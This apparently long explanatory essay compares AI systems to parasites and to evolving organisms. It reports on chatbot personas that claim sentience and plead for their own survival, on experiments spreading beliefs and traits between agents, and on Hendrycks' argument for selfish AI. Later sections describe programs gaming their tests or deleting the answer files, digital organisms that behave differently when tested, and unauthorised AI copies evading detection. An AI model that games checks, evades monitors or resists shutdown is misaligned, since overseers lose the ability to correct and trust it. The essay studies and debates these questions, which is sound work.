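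Lopez is right about the biology, since the cuckoo is a parasite even though the reed warbler raises its chick willingly. But the commenter's objection suggests a defence that people have and ants lack, because people can discover that their beliefs are false. One user quoted by CivAI thought for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, but gave up the belief after a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged ChatGPT's claims.

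The harm to users can be severe. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. Because the study included only people who reported harm, its figures don't show how common such harm is. Lopez thinks that psychosis and the Spiral personas are related but distinct.

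Douglas disagrees with Lopez about what is being copied. Lopez treats the persona as the parasite, but Douglas compares the persona to a symptom. Douglas thinks the parasite is the cultural variant behind the persona, a pattern of ideas and phrases that can exist in both models and people. Like a virus, the pattern can't do anything by itself.

So a persona's good intentions don't guarantee safety. A persona might sincerely wish its user well while the pattern behind it spreads by taking over her life. Personas might also come to plead for their survival just because patterns that produce pleading spread better. A user could not tell from a plea's sincerity whether helping the persona would be good for her.

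### Have the personas diverged?

Douglas predicted that if selection were acting strongly on these patterns, they should specialise. Some would suit long private relationships and others rapid posting on Reddit, and they would appeal to different kinds of people. If they still looked much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection, and so against his theory.

By late 2026 there was much less to observe. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral after the first withdrawal. Posts fell sharply after the second, according to TechRepublic's summary of reporting by The Verge, though about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active. Many such accounts drew little or no response from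 readers, according to *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), and a pattern that hardly anyone copies has little chance to evolve.

None of these reports describes the specialised types that Douglas expected, but none includes a search for types among the surviving personas. Douglas also said that specialisation would take longer if the phenomenon stayed small. The evidence so far counts slightly against strong selection.

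Pollak's *Spiralware* surveys a related market of apps that offer users a spiritual awakening, including "higher selves", imitations of famous gurus, fortune-tellers and companions for psychedelic trips. This variety may resemble the specialisation that Douglas predicted, but people designed these products and sell them. One began as a free chatbot that the entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant had trained on his own writings. Within about 18 months, it had moved to his own platform and then become a paid feature of a streaming service.

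The personas' similarity is also poor evidence that they spread from one user to another. Lopez produced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, months before the first wave of cases. Similar personas could therefore arise independently, because models tend to respond to certain conversations in the same way.

An experiment with AI agents supports this explanation. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to spread a belief, such as a deep love of whales or the supremacy of AI over people. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file ended up promoting the belief. To make the beliefs more infectious, they had a language model rewrite the first agent's instructions over several rounds and scored each version by how well the belief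 spread.

The beliefs spread, though harmful ones spread less readily, and a brief warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. Whatever the belief, the infectious versions tended to mention consciousness, persistence and science fiction, and to use words such as "resonance", "mirrors" and "echoes". Selection can therefore produce infectious ideas when researchers set it up deliberately. But the mystical vocabulary seems to come partly from the models, so finding it in thousands of Reddit posts doesn't prove that one post led to another.

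People may also have written some of what seems to be written by AI. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces the stories that made Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, famous. One was about a religion whose followers called themselves Crustafarians. Its absurd humour and mock-religious language looked more like a person's creative writing than something the agents had developed among themselves.

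### The company as exploiter

A rival reading of these cases is that companies exploit people and AI is their tool, just as a hook harms fish but the angler is the predator. Brown and Brooks come close to this view, since the gains they describe go to technology companies and advertisers.

The personas can be read the same way. A commenter on Douglas's essay suggested that a model trained to win approval or hold people's attention would learn to produce vaguely spiritual talk for users who liked it. No idea would have to spread from person to person. The timing fits, because Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, although GPT-4o had been available since the previous May. The surge came just after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March. A forum post, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, alleges that OpenAI released a version that April despite an internal warning that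 it flattered people excessively. It also alleges that testers had returned to that version more often. The post names no documents for this, and its author drafted it partly with AI, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI knew.

One way to decide between the two readings is to see what happens when the company's interests conflict with the spread of the personas. OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite pleas from devoted users, and the phenomenon shrank. That favours the hook reading, because a parasite with its own means of spreading should have been harder to switch off.

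But users got GPT-4o back once, in August 2025, and an OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for its return. The campaign was still going more than a year later. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a supporter's proposal from October 2026 for OpenAI to publish the model's weights. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable computers could run and copy the model, and the company could no longer withdraw it. GPT-4o would then gain copies because of its effect on its users, which is much closer to biological fitness than a rise in OpenAI's revenue.

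The answer affects what a government should do. A government can fine a company that profits from harming its customers, or make it change the product, but it can't fine an idea that people and machines pass on for free. Douglas suggests removing Spiral material from training data and making chatbots less likely to adopt whatever persona a user proposes. These changes could help even if no company was trying to exploit anyone.

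### People as the parasites

The treatise in *Erewhon* also raises the reverse possibility, that man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Duvenaud similarly worries that unproductive people would come to seem a burden on a machine economy.

Whether AI or humans are the parasite makes a large difference to what we should expect. An AI system that lives on people's attention or money would ruin itself if it ruined all of those people, though parasites do sometimes kill their hosts. People could also fight back by withdrawing what the system needed, as a reef fish does when it stops visiting a wrasse that bites. If AI is the parasite, then, the more likely danger is relative disempowerment.

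If people were the parasites, the machine economy would lose nothing without them, so they would have no leverage in threatening to withdraw. Hosts also tend to evolve defences. Some birds, for example, throw out eggs that don't look like their own. The equivalent in Pueyo's thought experiment is a firm that stops paying dividends and outgrows rivals that still pay them. Absolute disempowerment becomes more likely in this case, even if nobody in such a firm dislikes people.

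A company could move from needing people to being burdened by them without changing its product. An AI company that earns its money from household subscriptions needs households that can pay. If most of its customers later became automated firms, it could lose every household and still keep most of its revenue. The share of its revenue that came from people would be one measure of this shift.

A more hopeful comparison puts people in the place of the cuckoo. A reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick because it responds to the chick's calls, even though the chick will never do anything for it. AI systems built to care for people might likewise support them long after people had stopped being useful. But warblers that reject cuckoo eggs raise more young of their own, so natural selection works against feeding cuckoos. People would have to keep competition between firms from selecting against AI systems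 that cared for them.

In an automated economy, consuming without producing would not be enough to make people parasites. A pension fund has less money each time it pays a retired teacher, but she is not its parasite, because the fund exists to pay her. Likewise, an automated economy that people owned and directed would exist to support them. People could become its parasites only if it had begun to grow and copy itself for no one's benefit, and by then they would already have lost control of it.

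## Why parasites usually spare their hosts, and when they do not

A head louse soon dies without its host, so a parasite that harms its host can also harm itself. But the growth that harms a host often helps the parasite reach the next one, so parasites don't always evolve to do less harm. A virus that multiplies quickly, for example, puts more copies into every cough, but it also makes its host more likely to die within days and stop spreading it. Biologists call this the trade-off between virulence and transmission. Until the 1980s, most biologists thought parasites would always evolve to do less harm, according to Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021), in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*.

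### A parasite that kills half its hosts

A short formula shows where the balance lies:

*R*₀ = *β*(*α*) / (*μ* + *γ* + *α*)

*R*₀ is the number of new infections that one infected host causes when almost no other host has had the disease. Transmission, *β*, is the number of hosts that an infected host infects per day, and virulence, *α*, is the daily risk of death that the infection adds. The host's daily risk of dying from anything else is *μ*, and its daily chance of recovering is *γ*. An infection ends when the host recovers or dies, so its average length in days is 1 divided by *μ* + *γ* + *α*. The notation *β*(*α*) means that transmission depends on virulence.

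Suppose *μ* + *γ* = 0.1, so that a nonlethal infection would last ten days on average, and that transmission is proportional to the square root of virulence, with *β* = √(10*α*). A parasite must then become four times as virulent to double its transmission.

| Virulence (*α*) | New infections per day (*β*) | Average length | Total new infections (*R*₀) | Hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 8 days | 4 | 20% |
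| 0.1 | 1 | 5 days | 5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 days | 4 | 80% |

The parasite spreads most at *α* = 0.1. Setting the slope of *R*₀ to zero gives *μ* + *γ* + *α* = 2*α*, so the virulence that maximizes spread is *μ* + *γ*. The trade-off stops the parasite from becoming as deadly as possible, but at this virulence it still kills half of the hosts it infects.

The result depends on how transmission rises with virulence. If transmission rose in direct proportion, *R*₀ would keep rising however deadly the parasite became. *R*₀ peaks at an intermediate virulence only if the curve flattens, so that each further increase in virulence adds less transmission than the last. The best virulence also depends on how quickly hosts die of other causes or recover. If *μ* + *γ* doubled to 0.2, the best virulence would also double, because a parasite gains less by preserving a host that will soon die or recover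 anyway.

### Where the theory fails

*The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015), a review of the research, found surprisingly few direct demonstrations of the trade-off. Experimenters often measure weight loss or anaemia, but the formula requires death rates. There are some good examples, however. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports that strains causing worse eye swelling in infected birds also spread faster to healthy ones. Among wild rabbits, extremely deadly strains of the myxoma virus soon gave way to less deadly ones, though virulence rose again once the rabbits began to evolve resistance.

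Some parasites have to kill their hosts to spread. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, for example, grows its stalk only after its host ant has died. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that if each increase in virulence adds more transmission than the last, the best strategy is to be as virulent as possible.

Other parasites, such as smallpox virus and tuberculosis bacteria, can survive outside the body for a long time before reaching a new host. A comparison of 16 human respiratory parasites found that the longer-lasting ones tended to be deadlier, but this pattern isn't general. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* lists 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment, and they show no consistent link between virulence and transmission. Models have also shown that insect-borne diseases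 need not be especially deadly, though biologists once expected them to be because a patient too weak to stand can still infect a mosquito.

Virulence also tends to be higher early in an epidemic, when uninfected hosts are plentiful and rapid spread matters more than a long infection. Vaccines can also increase virulence. Vaccines against Marek's disease keep chickens alive without stopping them from passing on the virus, so strains that would once have killed their hosts too quickly to spread can persist.

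Competition inside a host can also favor more harmful parasites. If several strains infect one animal, a strain that grows slowly leaves more of the animal to its rivals. In mice with malaria, the most harmful strain dominated mixed infections. Apps competing for one person's evening are in a similar position, because another app can take any hour that one leaves free.

### From parent to child, or between strangers

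A parasite that passes only from parent to child needs its host to survive and reproduce, so selection usually favours parasites that do little harm. A parasite that passes between unrelated hosts can spread even from a host that never reproduces. Cressler and colleagues found strong support for the idea that this difference affects how harmful parasites are. Among the worms that infect fig wasps, for instance, the species that spread more between unrelated wasps do more harm. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports that passing a virus from parent plants to their offspring made it less harmful.

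Lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, can burst a cell and infect others, or insert its genes into the cell's DNA and multiply as the cell divides. In one experiment, a strain that mostly burst cells did better at first, but a strain that mostly stayed inside cells overtook it once few uninfected cells were left.

Parasites that pass from parent to child can still be harmful. *Wolbachia* bacteria in the wasp *Asobara tabida* pass from mother to offspring, yet two strains can spread by killing the daughters of females that don't carry them. These deaths occur outside the infected line, so they don't hurt the bacteria.

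Ideas also pass both from parent to child and between strangers. Parents who teach their children how to store grain are more likely to have grandchildren who learn it if the method works. A chain letter spreads as long as people are willing to forward it. A chatbot's ideas spread more like the chain letter, because the chatbot can repeat them to millions of strangers in a day, whether or not those people go on to do well.

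### The Xhosa cattle-killing

Kulveit argues in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* that ideas, like parasites, have so far been limited in how much they can harm their hosts, because they have needed living people to remember them and pass them on. He notes that there are many versions of Black Forest cake, but no recipe that kills the cook. Ideas can still do great harm, and he thinks the worst of those that last tend to harm outsiders, much as the wasp's bacteria do.

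His main example of the limit is the Xhosa cattle-killing of 1856–57. The prophet Nongqawuse reported that spirits said witchcraft had tainted the herds, and that the returning dead would bring healthy animals to replace them. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) explains why this prophecy seemed reasonable at the time. The Xhosa had lost a series of wars, and much of their land, to the British. A lung disease that arrived by ship in 1853 was killing their cattle, and one chief had lost 2,400 of his 2,500 animals.

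About 85% of Xhosa men took part in killing the 400,000 cattle over thirteen months. Besides the 40,000 people who starved, at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. Kulveit argues that nobody believes the prophecy today because it destroyed the community that carried it.

The history supports a weaker version of this claim. Earlier prophets had also told the Xhosa to kill cattle, though only those of certain colours, and Peires finds that the expectation of a redeemer remained powerful well into the twentieth century, long after the famine. The Xhosa also survived, and more than nine million now live in South Africa. The order to destroy all the food probably lost its followers mainly because the dead did not rise. If so, the limit came largely from people seeing that the idea had failed, which happened too late for those who starved.

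This makes the limit less reliable than a comparison with parasites suggests. As one reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out, people can avoid an idea when they see its followers suffer, but they get no warning if everyone adopts it at once or the damage comes much later. The belief that AI systems are humanity's rightful successors could spread for decades before anyone saw how much harm it did.

### Culture made by machines

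Kulveit thinks that even this imperfect limit would disappear for ideas that spread mainly between AI systems. He compares them to a pathogen that lives in one species and occasionally infects another. Rabies kills almost everyone who develops symptoms but keeps spreading, because it passes between dogs and other animals and hardly ever between people. Visher and colleagues report that viruses from bats tend to be deadlier in people than viruses from primates, and to spread less well from person to person.

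Kulveit and colleagues' original paper describes how AI could come to dominate culture, including beliefs, values and habits as well as art. AI can offer people more patience and affection than they easily get from one another, and can write a song for a single listener at almost no cost. As more people use it, anyone who avoids it will miss more of what others are talking about. AI systems might eventually become a large part of the audience, and ideas would then spread partly because machines could easily understand and repeat them.

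An early, harmless example came in May 2024, when Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off. The advice came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article to recommend an eighth of a cup of glue.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the posts and articles entered the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, released more than a year later.

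Sydney shows that AI systems can preserve and reproduce a cultural variant, but it spread because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that an idea could spread without human help. It did little harm, and companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behaviour.

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over culture even while their own art flourished. They compare this relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Under absolute disempowerment, people would no longer be able to understand the culture around them or benefit from it, and machines could sustain an ideology hostile to them.

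### Ideas and traits that pass between models

Researchers have begun to test whether ideas can spread between AI systems. Besides the teams of coding agents described earlier, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied chains of agents that met in pairs and exchanged messages. Each agent then forgot the conversation and kept only its files, so an idea survived only if the agent had written it down and later passed it on. An idea that is passed on in one meeting out of five will keep spreading if each agent meets more than five others, because its *R*₀ is then above 1.

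Some ideas survived ten such steps, but their content often changed. In one chain, a message about the rights of AI systems turned into a general promise to treat the next agent as a mind that mattered, and it spread just as well. Agents tended to retell ideas in forms they found more acceptable and, as in the coding teams, resisted harmful ones. Something other than the death of human carriers was therefore limiting the harm, most likely the way companies had trained the models, so weaker training would probably allow more harm.

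Models can also pass on traits through text that doesn't express them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a model that it was obsessed with, for example, cats, and then had it continue lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a model to love a particular animal and had it reword text. Training another model on the reworded text raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The effect occurred even though they had filtered out unfaithful rewordings, and even when the text contradicted the preference.

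The effect may be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If this is right, the effect matters less for companies that train whole models on AI-written text. Either way, a trait spreads this way only when somebody trains one model on another's output.

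AI agents have also interacted in much larger numbers on Moltbook. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and finds many of the statistical patterns of human online communities. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites studies showing that conversations were shallow, agents rarely exchanged replies, and many posts were near-duplicates. The agents copied a great deal, but these studies give little evidence that they built on each other's ideas, which a lasting culture of their own would require.

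### Why losing the limit might not matter

Even if ideas came to spread mainly between AI systems, they would not necessarily become more harmful to people. Simian foamy virus lives in monkeys and apes and sometimes infects people they bite. Like rabies, it does not depend on people to spread, but it has caused no known illness in them. When a parasite does not depend on a host, selection favours neither sparing nor harming that host.

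One reader objected that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa people to carry them, so by Kulveit's reasoning world culture should have evolved to be as bad for the Xhosa as possible. Another asked why such ideas would be hostile rather than indifferent. These are good objections to the claim that AI culture would tend towards human extinction, but Kulveit claims only that such a culture could be arbitrarily bad for people. He thinks ideas are more likely to lead people to spend their resources on spreading them than to cause mass self-destruction.

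Xhosa history also shows how much harm indifference can do. The colonists' ideas about farming and property could spread without the Xhosa adopting them or dying. But the colonists wanted land, and after the famine almost all the land the Xhosa had left went to white settlers and the colony's African allies.

Ideas that spread between AI systems would similarly be most dangerous where they competed with people for resources. An idea that led agents to fill spare files with essays about whales would waste a little storage, but one that led agents managing company budgets to buy computing power to spread it could take money and electricity that people needed. People's resistance to strange ideas would not protect them, because the idea could spread without persuading any person.

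### Who pays for culture

Davidson objects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that people would still be the paying audience. AI might produce nearly all songs, films and news, but if people kept most of the money, producers would have to make what people wanted. Someone whose chatbot exploited her would visibly do badly and lose influence, and others would copy people who were doing well. Even ideas that circulated only among AI systems would face some pressure, because customers would prefer systems that were good for them.

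Kulveit replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely determines them. His example was anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing political debate in America and, he believes, what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that made culture, so they would still control this influence on their wants. But the owners might be a few companies that earned more by holding people's attention than by helping them flourish.

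Another participant in the discussion doubted that producing most of the culture would be enough to control it. The participant suggested that French aristocrats read Voltaire, although he attacked their privileges, because no writer on their side was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If groups that favoured humans funded only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their work might still be about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers who preferred it could choose it. That would help only if people still chose what they read. If an assistant selected and summarised the news for them each morning, they might never see these groups' work.

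Davidson accepts that cultures very hostile to people could develop once people had lost their money and legal protection. His objection is therefore strongest while people still own most of the economy. Ownership would protect them less if their culture taught them to give up their property, as the Xhosa did when they killed their cattle.

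## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

Ideas that pass between AI systems can evolve even if the systems do not. Some researchers think AI systems will evolve too, and that natural selection will favour those that secure their own survival in ways that harm people. AI could then come to resist human control even though nobody designed it to.

### Lewontin's conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1970 that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants reproduce more than others because of their differences. None of these conditions requires genes or living bodies, so they can apply to anything that people or machines copy.

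The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI will meet all three conditions. He compares AI to web browsers. Google's Chrome won users with features such as tabs and pop-up blockers, and rivals imitated it. Microsoft eventually replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. Later browsers resemble the successful earlier ones, and Hendrycks counts that as heredity even though browsers don't have offspring.

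The unit of selection, meaning the thing that spreads or dies out, could be a model, an agent, a prompt or a firm.

| Unit of selection | What varies | Why later versions resemble earlier ones | Why some spread more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Design, training data, behaviour | Engineers reuse designs, data and methods | Companies release some versions and retire others |
| Agent | Instructions, tools, memory | Users copy and adapt agents that work | Users keep the agents they find useful |
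| Prompt | Wording | People and machines copy the text | It scores well on a test, or readers repost it |
| Firm | How much work it delegates | Managers keep routines that pay | Profitable firms grow and others imitate them |

One unit can change while another stays the same. A company may run a million copies of a model at once, but the copies are identical, so selection has no differences to act on. If two agents use the same model but users copy one agent's instructions more often, those instructions spread while the model stays the same. Similarly, insurers that delegate work to AI could drive out those that don't, even if every insurer bought the same unchanging AI system.

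Meeting Lewontin's conditions doesn't settle how a population will change, because whoever makes the copies can also alter them. An equation that George Price published in 1970, which Hendrycks uses to apply Darwin's theory outside biology, separates the two effects:

Change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × *d*)/*W*

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, *W* is the average of *w*, and *d* is the average difference in *z* between an individual and its copies. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made in copying.

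Suppose half of the AI agents that handle insurance claims decide doubtful claims alone (*z* = 1) and half refer them to a person (*z* = 0). The next year, insurers replace each agent that decides alone with three copies and each of the others with one. The first term is 0.25, so the share that decide alone rises from 50% to 75%. But if engineers retrain a third of the copies that would have decided alone to refer doubtful claims to a person, the second term is −0.25 and the share stays at 50%. Engineers could therefore cancel the effect of selection for a dangerous trait if they noticed it and wanted to.

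### Why selection might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene that made them care for every cub would soon disappear.

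He expects competition between companies to have a similar effect on AI agents. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and nobody is watching. It will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Agents that only appear useful could spread too, since customers who can't tell them from useful ones will also pay for them.

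Agents could also spread by being hard to remove. Suppose a hundred insurers buy a claims system that is easy to replace, and another hundred buy one that stores records in a format no other system can read. Each year, 20% of the remaining users drop the first system and 5% drop the second. After five years, 33 insurers still have the first and 77 have the second, so the system that is harder to remove has 70% of the remaining users. This would happen even if no insurer wanted to be locked in and the system had no goal of surviving.

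Animals evolve to help one another mostly when they are helping relatives or can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition would protect people, because AI systems would not be our relatives and would have little to gain from our help once they could do everything better than we can. He also thinks they could evolve very quickly, since software can go through many generations in the time it takes to raise a child.

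His definition of selfishness is very broad, however. It covers an AI system that takes over a job and leaves people out of work, even if the system has no concept of a person, so a power loom would also count as selfish. Competition may well favour AI that is selfish in this sense, but it doesn't follow that such AI would deceive its owners or refuse to let them switch it off.

### Domestication

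In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich say Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's conditions to argue that AI evolves, and those conditions apply to a farmer breeding sheep as well as to wolves hunting deer. But his prediction that AI will become selfish depends on selection being blind, with nobody deciding which animals breed.

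Under domestication, people decide which animals breed. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from mating, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient. These dogs still fully meet Lewontin's conditions. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems similar to dogs in this respect, since companies decide which models to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild.

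They add that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In typical biological evolution, small random changes pass from parent to offspring. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, sometimes redesign a system from scratch, and can foresee some of the effects of a change. The more they do this, the less we can learn about AI from the history of wild animals.

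Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI to kill. Safety depends on which traits the breeders select for, and Hendrycks thinks competition largely determines this. A manager may prefer a cautious agent but still buy a ruthless one because her rivals have. Hendrycks therefore regards nearly all commercial AI development as natural selection, even though people make every choice.

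Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Nuclear power has also become safer under strict regulation, though early critics expected competition to erode its standards.

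But passengers find out when a plane crashes, and courts can make the airline pay. Airlines also had to satisfy regulators who could ground their planes. A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim may never learn that the refusal was wrong. The examples show that markets can select for safety when someone detects failures and penalizes the company responsible, which is harder with AI. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that its engineers often don't understand how it works.

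Boudry and Friederich don't think selection is blind just because the people doing it don't understand the underlying mechanism. Farmers chose which plants to keep for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. But farmers sometimes got results they hadn't chosen. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

### Tierra and the Darwin Gödel Machine

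*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, PNAS, April 2026), by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection, but Müller and colleagues are much less confident that AI will stay in a breeder scenario.

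*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, by the biologist Thomas Ray (1991), describes Tierra, the best-known digital ecosystem. Ray set aside a block of computer memory with room for 60,000 instructions and put in one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time. Small random errors made some of them different, and Ray did not score them or choose which survived.

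A Tierra program finds the next piece of code it needs by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, much as a molecule binds to any other molecule of the right shape. The match can be in a neighbouring program's code. Parasites soon evolved that copied themselves by running their neighbours' code. Ray reports that programs immune to the parasites evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the immunity.

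Some hosts then evolved into parasites of the parasites. Ray explains in *hyper-parasites* that when a parasite ran their code, these hosts captured its processor and used it alongside their own to produce two offspring at once. This could quickly eliminate the parasites. Later, groups of these hyper-parasites cooperated by passing control of a processor from one to another. The University of Delaware Messenger describes a cheat that evolved among them and kept control instead of passing it on.

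Ray had programmed none of these strategies. Tierra is therefore good evidence that simple programs with no intelligence can evolve to exploit each other once they copy themselves and compete for resources. It is weaker evidence that they would evolve much greater abilities. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* notes that Tierra and similar systems did not keep evolving indefinitely, perhaps because their environments were too small and too uniform.

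The programs also couldn't escape, because Ray ran them on a virtual computer, a simulated machine with its own language. On a real computer they were only data. He used a virtual computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that people couldn't eradicate. He thought ordinary computer viruses were unlikely to evolve, since almost any random change to normal code stops it from working. AI agents may not have this limitation, because they can rewrite code deliberately and test whether the new version runs.

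Researchers introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It keeps an archive of coding agents, selects one, and uses a language model to write a modified version. It then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it works well enough. Since the agents write code, a better one may also be better at improving its successors. Müller and colleagues think such techniques bring AI closer to an ecosystem.

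Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people set the tests. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of having successors depends mainly on how well it solves two sets of coding problems that people chose, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment. This makes the system a very fast breeding programme. In Tierra, by contrast, programs had no test to pass except survival.

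However, breeders can set the test and still not get what they want. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples. Researchers used artificial evolution to repair a faulty program for sorting numbers, and scored each version on whether its output was in order. One version always returned an empty list, which the test accepted because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the faulty scoring then gave it and all its competitors perfect marks. The researchers noticed both problems and fixed them by changing the tests or the rules. They might have taken much longer to notice similar problems in programs running a company.

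### Cows, chess computers and control

Müller and colleagues' main objection to the comparison with domestication is that people select AI for a different kind of trait. Farmers have bred cows to give more milk, which doesn't make them better at escaping, but AI companies select for intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selecting for intelligence makes AI both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control.

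Boudry replies that people have spent decades selecting chess computers for greater ability. The computers now play far better than any grandmaster and are as easy to switch off as ever. He thinks a desire to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and doesn't appear just because a system gets cleverer.

Chess computers are good evidence that ability alone doesn't produce a will to dominate. But they can only play chess, and can't write to their operators or find a flaw in a computer's security, so playing better gives them no new way to avoid control. A general agent that becomes better at programming and at predicting people gains new ways to avoid control, even if it has no wish to use them. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that a chess program has no idea what it is or how people trained it, and they report a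 widespread expectation that companies will have strong reasons to build systems that know such things about themselves. We therefore can't learn much from chess computers about whether people could control a general agent that pursued something they didn't want.

Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that understands how people select it and pretends to be obedient. They think this argument is nearly circular, since a system would already need to be selfish to have a reason to pretend. Their objection is fair if the argument is meant to explain how selfishness first arises. But if selfishness could arise in another way, for example because training rewarded a system for winning at any cost, that system could then have a reason to pretend.

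### Containment that selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will favour the systems that evade it. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. Suppose a million unauthorised copies of an AI agent are running on other people's computers, and 1,000 of them happen to be undetectable by the software that searches for them. A search deletes 99% of the others, leaving 9,990, so the undetectable copies rise from 0.1% of the total to about 9%. A second search raises their share to 91%, so a third would miss most of the remaining copies.

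*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a similar case. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

The test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it. Ofria made the test inputs random, like those in the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms then evolved to do these tasks only some of the time. One that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

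These organisms had no minds, so deception doesn't require intelligence or a wish to deceive. Ofria eventually stopped the deception by tracking each family of organisms over time and deleting any member that would have copied itself faster than its ancestor. This worked because he could observe every organism, but nobody can observe every computer on the internet.

Boudry accepts that people might never completely eliminate AI systems that had "gone feral", or begun copying themselves without human control. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Obedient AI would help to hunt the feral kind. One reader of his essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so AI with docile ancestors might stay fairly docile too.

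Boudry is also reassured that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, but this is because parasites depend on their hosts. Feral AI would depend on computers and electricity, and would need people only as long as people kept these running.

### The exchange in PNAS

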